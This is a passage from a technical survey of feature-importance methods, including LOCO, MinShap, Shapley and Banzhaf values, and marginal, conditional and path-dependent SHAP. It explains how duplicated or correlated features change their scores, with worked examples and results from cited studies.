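| X2 | 2 |
| N | 0.38 |
| N and X2 | 0.38 |

The drop from 2 to 0.38 shows that N carries much of the information in X1. König and colleagues prove more generally that if adding features to G changes a feature's score, the added features are related to that feature even after accounting for the rest of G. An analyst can use this to find which columns make a feature redundant.

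G may also include variables that aren't inputs to the model. For example, a bank could test how much its model relies on income beyond what income reveals about a customer's age, even if the model doesn't use age.

A non-zero score doesn't prove that a feature is informative about the target, unless G contains all the other features. Suppose one microphone records a voice and traffic noise, and a second records only the traffic. By itself, the second recording contains no information about the voice, but a model can subtract it from the first. If G is empty, shuffling the second recording raises the error because the two recordings no longer match. With a small G, the model may also have to extrapolate again. König and colleagues accept this when the aim is to learn how a model behaves on unusual inputs, for example in a safety check.

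### Difficulties with estimation

The theory of conditional permutation assumes perfect conditional draws, but a real table rarely has two cases that match on every other feature. Software can instead shuffle the feature of interest within bins of cases that have similar values of the features most correlated with it. Zhu and Apley point out that the bins must be wide when there are many such features, so the model may still have to extrapolate. Wide bins also give redundant features some importance. If a model uses only X1, and the software shuffles X1 within bins of C one standard deviation wide, the score of X1 is about 0.15 before halving, when it should be 0.

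Another method predicts the feature from the others and adds the prediction error of a randomly chosen case. Du and colleagues note that this requires the errors to be independent of the other features. The method would fail, for example, if income were much harder to predict for older people than for younger ones.

LOCO needs no conditional draws, but it compares two separately trained models, and flaws in either affect the score. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a target equal to 5W minus twice the sum of 20 other features, plus noise, with equal correlations between all the features. LOCO divided by the part of W's variance that the other features can't predict should be 25 at every correlation. With standard random forests, the estimate was too low and fell further as the correlation rose. The bias largely disappeared when they first fitted a linear regression and used the forest only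 for what the regression left unexplained. This approach suits targets that are roughly linear in the features.

Scores near zero raise a separate problem, because LOCO is an average of squares. Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate it with the square of a sample mean. The errors in this estimate have a bell-shaped distribution and shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n cases when the true mean is well away from zero, but they are lopsided and shrink in proportion to 1/n when it is zero. Ordinary confidence intervals assume the bell-shaped distribution and the 1/√n rate, so they can fail when the true mean is at or near zero.

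Their practical solution is to widen the interval on each side by the standard deviation of Y divided by √n. In the running example with noise of variance 0.5 and 1,000 cases, this adds 0.05 to each side. The true score of X1 at ρ = 0.99 is 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this interval. The widening alone exceeds 0.02 until the sample has more than 6,000 cases.

### MinShap

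In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) try to make the search for redundant features more stable. Like the Shapley value, their score is based on how much a feature adds when it enters the model after different sets of other features, but it uses the smallest of these amounts instead of the average. A feature is redundant if it adds nothing in at least one order of entry.

In one example, X1 has variance 1, X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and Y is X3 plus noise, where each noise term has variance 1. Together, the features explain 3 units of Y's variance. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add nothing, so their MinShap scores are 0. The least X3 adds in any order is 1, so it scores 1. LOCO gives the same three scores, while the Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83.

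With exact copies, MinShap has the same weakness as LOCO. Neither X1 nor its copy C adds anything once the other is included, so both score 0 and a selection rule based on the score drops both. Zheng and Raskutti assume that a single smallest set of features predicts as well as the full set, but with copies there are two, {X1, X2} and {C, X2}.

They also assume that a feature that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set. With squared error, this assumption fails for the earlier example Y = ZW + noise. W adds nothing on its own, so its MinShap score is 0, although removing it from the full set loses all the explained variance.

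In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, Zheng and Raskutti selected features using XGBoost models. They measured agreement between selections from different samples as the number of features in both selections divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical selections. Across four kinds of target, average agreement was between 0.78 and 0.98 for MinShap and between 0.67 and 0.74 for LOCO. When they repeated LOCO on many random halves of the data and kept only the features it selected often, its agreement rose to between 0.72 and 1.00, but this took much longer to compute. In small samples, MinShap missed many relevant features and selected less accurately than LOCO.

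More stable feature selection didn't always give better predictions. On data about 1,599 red wines, MinShap's selections with XGBoost agreed perfectly across training samples, compared with 0.69 agreement for LOCO, but the prediction errors were almost equal. On California house prices, MinShap with a random forest usually kept only income, latitude and longitude, while LOCO kept seven features. MinShap's selections again agreed perfectly, compared with 0.88 for LOCO, but the squared prediction error was about 8% higher with MinShap's features.

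## Shapley values computed over sets of features

LOCO gives X1 and its copy C scores of zero because it removes one column from the full table, which still contains the other copy. The Shapley value also includes each column's contribution to smaller tables that lack the other copy, so the two columns share some credit. Adding the copy can still raise or lower their combined score, as it can in totally randomized trees.

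### Definition by orderings

The Shapley value averages what a feature adds to the value v over all the orders in which the features can enter the table. With p features, this is

φ(j) = Σ_S |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other features and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in S enter before j. Du and colleagues describe the result as a weighted average of LOCO scores, because each term in square brackets is the LOCO score that j would have in a table containing only S and j.

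In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and C is an exact copy of X1. The three columns can enter in six orders:

| Order of entry | X1 adds | C adds | X2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, C, X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1, X2, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X2, X1, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, X1, X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, X2, X1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X2, C, X1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Each copy has half of X1's original score, the group total is still 1, and X2 is unaffected.

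Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one score satisfies four axioms, which *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists in modern form:

- *Efficiency*: the scores sum to the value of the full table. This is the demand for full division.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same value to every set of the others get the same score.
- *Null player*: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores 0.
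- *Linearity*: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

The axioms are enough to solve the example without listing orders. The value function v is the sum of two simpler ones. The first equals 1 when the set contains X1 or C, and the second equals 1 when it contains X2. Both are 0 otherwise. Under the first, X2 is a null player and gets 0, while X1 and C each get ½ by efficiency and symmetry. Under the second, X1 and C are null players and X2 gets 1. By linearity, the Shapley values for v are ½ for X1, ½ for C and 1 for X2.

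C is not a null player in the full example because it adds 1 to the empty set. This is why Zheng and Raskutti advise against selecting features by their Shapley values. A Shapley value of 0 implies a LOCO score of 0, but a feature with a LOCO score of 0 can have a large Shapley value.

Exact calculation is rarely possible. A table with 30 features has about a billion sets, and each needs its own model. Software can instead sample random orderings, as *A Marketplace for Data* proposes, but sampling can give identical columns different scores. In the running example, every ordering gives 1 to either X1 or C and 0 to the other, so after 100 random orderings the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 would not be unusual. The two scores sum to exactly 1 in every ordering, so sampling doesn't change the group total.

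Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid refitting by using SAGE, which fits one model to all the features. To find the value of a smaller set, they average the model's predictions over the likely values of the missing features, given the known ones. Anyone who knows X1 also knows C, so the model aX1 + bC + X2 gives the same scores for every a and b that sum to 1.

### Noisy copies

If we replace C with N, the noisy copy with variance 1 and correlation ρ with X1, then N enters before X1 in half of the orderings.

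- When N enters first, it adds ρ², and X1 later adds the remaining 1 − ρ².
- When X1 enters first, it adds 1, and N later adds nothing.

Averaging the two cases gives

X1: 1 − ρ²/2  N: ρ²/2.

At ρ = 0.5 the scores are 0.875 and 0.125, and at ρ = 0.99 they are 0.51 and 0.49. Both approach ½ as N becomes an exact copy, without the jump that masking causes in forests. They sum to 1 at every ρ, and X2's score stays at 1.

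Several noisy copies can take most of the credit from a clean measurement. Suppose the table holds X1 and nine readings of it, each with a correlation of 0.9 with X1 and its own independent noise. The number of readings that enter before X1, call it r, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Those r readings explain

rρ² / (1 + (r − 1)ρ²)

of X1's variance, and X1 adds the rest. Averaged over r, X1 scores 0.16 and each reading scores 0.09. X1 still makes all nine readings unnecessary, but an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.4 would tie with it.

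### The group total after k copies

Suppose a table contains feature j and k copies of it. In any ordering, only the first of these k + 1 columns to enter adds value, because the others repeat it. It adds whatever j would have added to the other features already present. The group's total Shapley value is therefore the average of this contribution over all orderings, and extra copies make the first column enter earlier on average.

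Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, derive the weights exactly. Let a(s) be the average value that j adds to a set of s other features in the original table. Then, after a small rearrangement of their formula,

group total = Σₛ w(s) · a(s), with s from 0 to p − 1,

w(s) = C(p − 1, s)/C(p + k, s) · (k + 1)/(p + k − s),

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from m. The first fraction is the probability that the first s columns all belong to other features. The second is the probability that the next column belongs to j. With no copies, every weight is 1/p. In a table that started with three features, the weights are:

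| Copies added | No other feature present | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The exact weights in each row sum to 1, so copying only moves weight from large sets to small ones. As k grows, a column of j almost always enters first, and the group total approaches a(0), which is v({j}), the feature's value when used alone. The argument assumes only that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains one, so it applies to features that overlap and to features that work together.

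As the number of copies grows, the group's total Shapley value approaches marginal importance and each column's score approaches zero. Even one copy matters in a wide table. With 30 features, an average of 14.5 others enter before j. If j has one copy, an average of 9.7 enter before the first of its two columns.

For tables of two or three features, the weights give a simple rule. The first copy changes the group total by

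(marginal importance − conditional importance) / 6.

In the running example, X1 has a marginal and a conditional importance of 1 before copying, so copying doesn't change the total. In tables with more features, the value that j adds to sets of intermediate size also counts.

The result also holds approximately for near-copies. Suppose each near-copy adds as much as the original to a set that contains no other copy, and at most a small amount ε to a set that already contains one. Han and colleagues prove that the group total then exceeds the total for exact copies by at most (k + 1)ε.

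### Overlapping features

A value function is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, so that a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. Features with overlapping information often behave this way. Moving weight to small sets then raises the group total. Han and colleagues illustrate this with three players, one of whom adds 3 alone, 2 on average when one other is present, and 1 when both are present. The player's Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. After one copy, the group total is

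½ · 3 + ⅓ · 2 + ⅙ · 1 = 7/3.

The total rises to 2.5 with two copies and 2.6 with three, and it approaches 3 as more are added. Han and colleagues prove that in submodular games the total never falls as copies accumulate. They also find, from the pattern of the weights, that the first copy brings the largest gain.

Zheng and Raskutti's chain example, in which each variable from X2 to Y is the previous one plus noise, shows the same inflation with ordinary features. X3 adds 3 on its own, an average of 1.5 when added to one other feature, and 1 when added to both. Adding a copy of X3 raises the group's total score from 1.83 for X3 alone to 2.17 for X3 and its copy. Because the scores must still sum to 3, X2 falls from 0.83 to 0.58 and X1 from 0.33 to 0.25.

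The two sellers with identical features are the extreme case, because the first listing to enter receives all the credit. If seller A adds k extra listings, she owns k + 1 of the k + 2 identical columns and receives (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the payment, which is ⅔ with one extra listing and 10/11 with nine.

Experiments with data owners fit this pattern, although owners contribute rows instead of columns. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on data pooled from several owners, one of whom submitted the same data repeatedly. They used forest-cover records and two image collections, and measured value by accuracy. On average, each additional owner improved accuracy by less, and the repeating owner's share of the Shapley total rose with the number of copies.

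Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, gave one party images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8 and another images of 2 and 8. The task was to recognise all three digits. When the second party entered four more times with the same images, its combined Shapley value rose and the first party's fell. Suppose a model recognises exactly the digits it was trained on, and the three digits are equally common. The second party's images are then worth ⅔ alone but add only ⅓ to the first party's images. The second party's Shapley value is 0.50 without copies, and its combined value is 0.61 with four.

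The theory in the same paper assumes that data add more value when the market already holds more data. Under that assumption, copying would lower the combined score, which doesn't match the experiment. The assumption that copies are redundant was better supported, since up to 50 copies of one digit's training images reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

### Features that work together

In Louppe's exclusive-or problem, where Y is true when exactly one of X1 and X2 is true, X1 gives no information about Y alone, but 1 bit once X2 is known. If we add k copies of X1, X1 and its copies get credit only when X2 enters before all k + 1 of them, which has probability 1/(k + 2). Their total therefore falls from ½ bit with no copies to ⅓ with one and ¼ with two, and X2 gets the rest. As k grows, their total approaches 0, which is also X1's marginal importance, although nobody can predict Y without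 X1 or a copy of it.

Copying a feature can lower the total Shapley value of the feature and its copy, even when the feature is highly correlated with another. In the earlier example, the target is the change between yesterday's weight and today's, and the two weights have a correlation of 0.99. Each weight explains 0.5% of the variance alone and adds 99.5% once the other is known, so each has a Shapley value of 50%. Adding a copy of yesterday's weight lowers the total for yesterday's weight and its copy from 50% to 33.5%.

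The example of Catav and colleagues, in which Y is true when f1 and at least one of f2 and f3 are true, falls between these cases. Measured in mutual information, f1 is worth 0.55 bits alone, 0.66 bits once f2 or f3 is known, and 0.75 bits once both are known. Its Shapley value is the average of the three, 0.65. Since f1 helps a little more in company, copying it lowers its group total slightly:

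| Copies of f1 added | Each f1 column | All f1 columns together | f2 and f3, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

With the third copy, the score of every f1 column falls below those of f2 and f3. Nearly all of the fall comes from dividing one score among four columns. Summing the scores of the f1 columns would still rank f1 first by a wide margin, even as the number of copies grows without limit.

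Splitting a feature into parts has the opposite effect from copying it. Suppose an analyst replaces X1 in the exclusive-or example with two columns, a fresh coin flip D and a column that is true when D and X1 differ. X1 can be worked out from the two columns together, but either one alone gives no information about it. Predicting Y now requires all three columns, so each scores ⅓, and the two parts of X1 together score ⅔, up from ½. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, apply the same arithmetic to a data owner who splits a dataset between two accounts. They conclude that no payment rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and stop owners from gaining by using false names.

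### Payments and the Banzhaf value

Han and colleagues call a score *replication robust* if a feature's copies together never score more than the feature did before it was copied. They consider scores that add up the value a feature brings to each set of other features, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. When v is submodular, such a score is replication robust if and only if, for every s, copying never increases the combined weight on sets of up to s other features. Shapley values fail this condition because copying shifts their weight to small sets.

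The Banzhaf value passes. After k copies, its group total is the original score multiplied by

(k + 1)/2ᵏ.

Adding k copies of a feature gives k + 1 identical columns. Each column receives credit only when the other k are absent, which happens in 1/2ᵏ of the equally weighted sets. Their total credit is therefore the original feature's credit multiplied by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is 1 for one added copy, ¾ for two and ½ for three. This multiplier doesn't depend on how the features interact, so the total cannot rise in the exclusive-or example either.

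That protection is a drawback when ranking features. With nine copies the multiplier is 0.02, so in the running example X1 and its copies would together score 0.02 against 1 for X2, while their combined Shapley value would still be 1. The Banzhaf value is better suited to a market that wants to discourage copying than to a scientist whose instruments happen to record the same quantity ten times.

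Banzhaf scores also need not sum to the value of the full table, and rescaling them so that they do can undo their robustness to duplication. If two sellers, A and B, offer identical features, each scores ½. If A lists her feature twice, each of the three listings scores ¼, so A still has ½ but B drops to ¼. A market that rescales the scores to pay out the full value gives A two thirds, as Shapley values do. Rescaling doesn't always cause this problem. In experiments with pooled data, Han and colleagues plotted the payoff of the owner who repeated data as a percentage of all payoffs and still found the Banzhaf value robust. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting raw and rescaled versions separately.

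Full payment and robustness to copying conflict more generally. *A Marketplace for Data* proves that a market with anonymous sellers cannot guarantee both. Two honest sellers, A and B, with identical features receive ½ each. If a third identical listing appears, it could belong to A or to a newcomer. Because sellers are anonymous, all three listings must be paid the same. To keep A from gaining by copying, its two listings can earn at most ½ together, so each listing earns at most ¼ and the total payout is at most ¾. The same limit applies when the three listings come from three honest sellers. The paper's method penalises features for being similar, which lowers the total payout.

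Burnat and Davidson measured the gains from false names in simulations with eight data owners, each holding 60 examples. One owner used three accounts, and the payment rule valued each account's data by the accuracy of a logistic regression:

| Payment rule | Owner splits data among three accounts | Owner splits data and adds duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value per account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf value per account | 0.93 | 0.70 |
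| Shapley value after merging similar examples | 1.61 | 0.96 |

Each number is the owner's total payment divided by the payment for honest reporting. Under Shapley values, most of the gain came from splitting, since duplicates raised the ratio only from 1.60 to 1.74. Merging similar examples before computing the scores removed the gain from duplicates and slightly modified copies, but it can't detect a split in which the accounts share no examples.

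The way to score a group depends on whether its members are parts of a fixed dataset or copies of a feature. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) considers owners who divide a fixed dataset among subsidiaries. If each subsidiary counts as one player, splitting can raise the owner's total. The paper proposes adding up the Shapley values of the individual data points instead, and proves that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four axioms and does not depend on how other owners arrange their data. For copied features, adding up the individual scores gives a group total that changes with the number of copies. Treating all copies as one player restores the original score exactly, because the players and their values are then the same as before copying.

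An analyst who knows which column is the original can use *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, which Burnat and Davidson describe as a method for cases with a reliable record of which data came from which. It takes a required order of precedence as input. In the running example, if C may enter only after X1, then X1 scores 1 and C scores 0. Identical columns are no longer treated equally, and the result is only as reliable as the record of where each column came from.

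## SHAP values for a fitted model

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides one prediction of a fitted model among the model's inputs. For example, a bank could use it to calculate how much income, age and other inputs each contribute to the difference between one applicant's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. The scores depend on what the calculation substitutes for the features it leaves out, and the two usual choices give very different scores for copied features.

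### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

SHAP scores a feature by estimating what the model would predict from only some of a case's values. A fitted model requires a number in every column, so SHAP fills the other columns with many alternative values and averages the predictions. A feature's score is its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when SHAP uses the feature's true value instead of the alternatives. The scores sum to the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction.

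- *Marginal SHAP*, also called interventional, draws the missing values from their overall distribution, whatever the known values are.
- *Conditional SHAP*, also called observational, draws them from cases that match the known values.

Suppose a man is 190 cm tall and his weight is missing. Marginal SHAP fills in weights from everyone in the data, including people who weigh 45 kg, while conditional SHAP uses only the weights of people who are 190 cm tall.

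Despite their names, neither version measures marginal or conditional importance, since both average over all feature orders. The names also confuse researchers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists two research groups as using interventional SHAP when they use conditional SHAP.

### Scores for exact copies

In the running example with C as an exact copy of X1, the model is aX1 + bC + X2, where a + b = 1. All features average 0, so the average prediction is 0. The case to explain has X1 = C = x1 and X2 = x2.

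Under marginal SHAP, revealing X1 changes the first term of the prediction from its average, 0, to ax1. It doesn't affect the term for C, so the order doesn't matter and the scores are

X1: ax1  C: bx1  X2: x2.

Under conditional SHAP, revealing X1 also reveals C, because the two always match. The prediction moves by ax1 + bx1 = x1 as soon as either is known, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the scores are

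X1: x1/2  C: x1/2  X2: x2.

For a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the prediction is 1 and the scores for X1, C and X2 are:

| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| a = ½, b = ½ | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2, 0, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| a = 3, b = −2 | 6, −4, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |

Each set of scores sums to 1. Marginal SHAP depends on a and b, which the data can't determine. Conditional SHAP is the same for all three models because they make the same predictions on every real case. But it gives C a score of 1 even when b = 0 and the model ignores C.

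A noisy copy that the model ignores also gets conditional credit. If the model is X1 + X2 and N is a noisy copy of X1 with correlation ρ and value n, then N scores ρn/2 and X1 scores x1 − ρn/2. When the model uses both correlated features, their conditional scores move towards each other. Chen and colleagues explained the model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 for an input whose features all equal 1. With independent features, both versions of SHAP give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, their conditional scores are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

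### From single predictions to a ranking

A score for one case can be positive or negative, and over a whole dataset the two largely cancel. Analysts therefore usually rank features by the average absolute score, which Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, writes as

Iⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|,

where φⱼ(xᵢ) is the SHAP score of feature j for case i, and n is the number of cases. A standard normal variable has an average absolute value of 0.80, so the running example gives:

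| Model | Marginal: X1, C | Marginal: X1 and C together | Conditional: X1, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2, before the copy | 0.80, – | 0.80 | 0.80, – |
| a = ½, b = ½ | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.80, 0 | 0.80 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| a = 3, b = −2 | 2.39, 1.60 | 3.99 | 0.40, 0.40 |

X2 scores 0.80 in every row. Under marginal SHAP, the group total is 0.80 · (|a| + |b|). This total stays the same when both coefficients are positive, so each of m equally weighted copies gets 1/m of the original score, compared with 1/m² under permutation importance. When the coefficients have opposite signs, the group total increases, here to five times its original value, and both copies would rank far above X2.

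Taking absolute values also breaks the additivity that holds for single predictions. When x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the model X1 + X2 gives scores of 2 and −1, which sum to the prediction of 1, but their absolute values sum to 3. Across the population, the average absolute scores of X1 and X2 sum to 1.60, while the prediction differs from its mean by only 1.13 on average.

This can inflate the total even under conditional SHAP. With the noisy copy at ρ = 0.9 and the model X1 + X2, X1 averages 0.50 and N averages 0.36. N adds no new information, but their total of 0.86 exceeds the original 0.80 because the two scores have opposite signs in some cases. Adding the scores of X1 and N within each case before taking absolute values brings the total back to 0.80. The same step corrects the 3.99 in the table.

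The ranking also reflects any noise the model has fitted. Loecher trained random forests on 120 cases with five features, one continuous and four with 2 to 20 categories. When none of the features affected the target, marginal SHAP still ranked those with many values higher, though the bias was weaker than for impurity importance. In one prediction of whether a Titanic passenger survived, the passenger's ID number received the second-largest score.

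### Should an unused copy get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that marginal SHAP is the correct version. They consider a model that returns x1 and ignores x2, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. When x1 = 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Conditional SHAP gives each feature ¼, while marginal SHAP gives ½ to x1 and 0 to x2.

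Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument. They separate a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The characteristics may influence one another in the world, but only the entered numbers cause the program's output. Changing one entered number leaves the others as they were, so the missing values should come from their overall (marginal) distribution. The original SHAP paper defined its scores using conditional averages but computed marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong, and they warn against trying to "improve" the software by estimating conditional averages better.

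They also tested both versions on linear models, using the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average as the true score. Marginal SHAP had smaller errors on both simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. But that product is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, so the test assumes that marginal SHAP is correct.

Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi raise a similar objection to conditional SHAP in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. They fitted a lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. If regulators required a model to ignore a certain feature, a non-zero score could make a compliant model appear to use that feature. They propose filling in missing values from a single reference case, which gives unused features a score of 0. In the running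 example, the copies would score a(x1 − r) and b(x1 − r), where r is the reference value, so the scores would still depend on a and b.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland oppose marginal SHAP for risk management because it evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. The 6 and −4 in the running example are scores of this kind.

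Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find serious problems with both versions. Conditional SHAP requires the analyst to decide which columns count as separate features. Suppose a model uses A, B and C, where C is a copy of B. Replacing C with B inside the model gives a two-input model that makes the same prediction for every real case, but the scores can change. If the prediction is A · B, and A and B are independent with mean 0, counting C as a separate feature raises A's share from a half to two thirds, as in the exclusive-or problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive characteristic and C a harmless-looking stand-in, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different results.

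Chen and colleagues' distinction between explaining the model and explaining the data settles much of this dispute, but not what to tell a person about copied inputs. Janzing and colleagues are right that a programmer can change the height entered in centimetres without changing the height in inches, but when a person grows, both change. If the model's coefficients for centimetres and inches are 3 and −2, and the marginal scores are 6 and −4, the 6 correctly describes the program but is of little use to a person who wants to know the effect of their height. The sum of the two scores, 2, is more useful.

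### Impossible inputs and difficult estimates

Like ordinary permutation, marginal SHAP often evaluates the model on feature combinations that can't exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table with X1, X2 and a third column equal to their product. When the calculation fixes the first two values and draws the third from its overall distribution, the third value almost never equals the product of the first two.

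In the running example, add the term kX1(X1 − C) to the model. It is zero for every real case, so the data can't determine k. When marginal SHAP knows only X1, it draws C from the whole population, and the term averages kx1². When it knows only C, the term averages k. When it knows both or neither, the term is zero. Averaging over the two orders adds

k(x1² − 1)/2

to the score of X1 and subtracts the same amount from C. With k = 1 and x1 = 2, an even split of 1 and 1 becomes 2.5 and −0.5. The term k(X1 − C)², which raised permutation importance, has no effect here, because it treats the copies alike and their scores must still sum to x1.

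Model builders can exploit this weakness to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe models by Slack and others that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs SHAP creates, so the models' SHAP explanations look fair.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs, but it requires the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. Estimating these distributions from cases with exactly the same known values doesn't work for continuous data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other case shares any of a person's values, the first known feature identifies the person and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get equal scores, including those the model doesn't use. Matching on similar values instead gives scores that depend on how similar the cases must be.

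Assuming that the features are jointly normal makes the task easier, but it is still slow. For the leukaemia data with 1,000 genes, Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop to estimate the quantities for conditional SHAP. Tuning and fitting an elastic net, which spreads credit through its coefficients, took seconds. They also found that estimates converge more slowly as correlation rises. With an exact copy, the usual formula fails because it inverts the features' covariance matrix, which has no inverse when two known columns are identical. According to its *Release notes* (2026), the Python library SHAP has warned about such matrices in its linear explainer since version 0.52 (May 2026).

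### What common software computes

Most software computes marginal SHAP unless the user asks for something else. The main exception concerns tree models.

SHAP's kernel explainer, which works with any model, replaces missing features with values from a background dataset, so its scores are marginal. Since version 0.47, it also selects only ten features by default. In a wide table, a feature whose credit is divided among five copies could therefore disappear from the explanation. SHAP's general explainer also accepts a background dataset, and the documentation describes using it to fill in missing features as the standard method. For a linear model, users can get conditional scores with the "Impute" option, which the documentation describes as sharing credit among correlated inputs. In R, *permshap* also computes scores relative to a background dataset.

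Since version 0.47 (March 2025), SHAP's default setting for tree models has been "auto", which gives marginal scores if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it gives a third type of score, called *path-dependent*. To compute these scores, the software follows both branches when a tree splits on a missing feature, and weights each branch by the number of training cases that went down it. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, computes path-dependent scores by default.

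Kumar and colleagues classify this version as conditional, but it gives no credit to features that the trees don't use. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that it implicitly treats the features used for splits as independent of the others. Suppose X1 takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, C is its copy, and two trees each predict the value exactly. The average prediction is 2.5, so for a case with the value 4, the SHAP values of X1 and C must add up to 1.5. One tree uses X1 for all its splits. The other splits first on X1, into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and then on C within each half.

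| Version | X1 and C, tree uses only X1 | X1 and C, tree uses X1 first, then C |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.5, 0 | 0.875, 0.625 |
| Path-dependent | 1.5, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |

In the second tree, path-dependent SHAP divides the credit even less evenly than marginal SHAP does, so it isn't a compromise between marginal and conditional SHAP. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that it can also give different scores for two trees that return the same prediction for every possible input, which marginal and conditional SHAP can't do.

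### Experiments with recoded features

Common ways of preparing data can create copies. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of replacing one smoking variable with two columns, "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". Each column determines the other, so an explanation may give high scores to both or to only one. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the columns made from one variable.

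Their experiments tested recodings that discard information, by grouping age into ranges and merging categories of race. They used XGBoost models and US census data from Virginia to predict income for 46,144 people and public health coverage for 25,524. Grouping changed age's importance rank by as many as 20 places. When age was the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. For one person, they kept the model fixed and replaced age with the median of one of 12 equally wide ranges. The size of age's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. They also showed that a company could choose age ranges that hide the importance of age while barely changing the model's predictions.

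Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that grouping age changes the model's input. For the kernel explainer, he proves that grouping age before it reaches a fixed model gives the same scores as directly changing the ages of the person and the background cases. With three equally wide ranges, for example, the model treats everyone younger than about 41 as 29.2 years old. Part of any change in the score therefore correctly describes a different input.

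Patel trained a random forest on 32,561 people in an older US census dataset to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. He first removed a column that recoded education as a number, because keeping both education columns would have split the same information between them. He then explained the predictions for 120 other people, with age as recorded and with age grouped in six ways, and ran the kernel explainer several times to measure its random variation. In all six groupings, the change in age's score was larger than this variation, typically 2.4 to 59 times as large. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in age's score with no change in their predicted class.

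The rankings, however, barely changed: for each grouping, the median rank correlation with the original ranking was above 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. With 12 features, a fall from first place to fifth would reduce the rank correlation to 0.93 or lower, so the drop that Hwang and colleagues illustrate was not typical of Patel's data. The studies used different models and datasets, and Hwang and colleagues emphasise the largest changes while Patel reports medians.

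## Dependency-based measures

SHAP scores for copied features depend on the fitted model and on how the software fills in missing values. Dependency-based measures calculate directly from the data, without a fitted model, how strongly the target depends on a feature or a set of features. Exact copies therefore get equal scores, no matter how a regression or a forest would divide its weight between them. The copies' group total can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the measure.

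### One feature at a time

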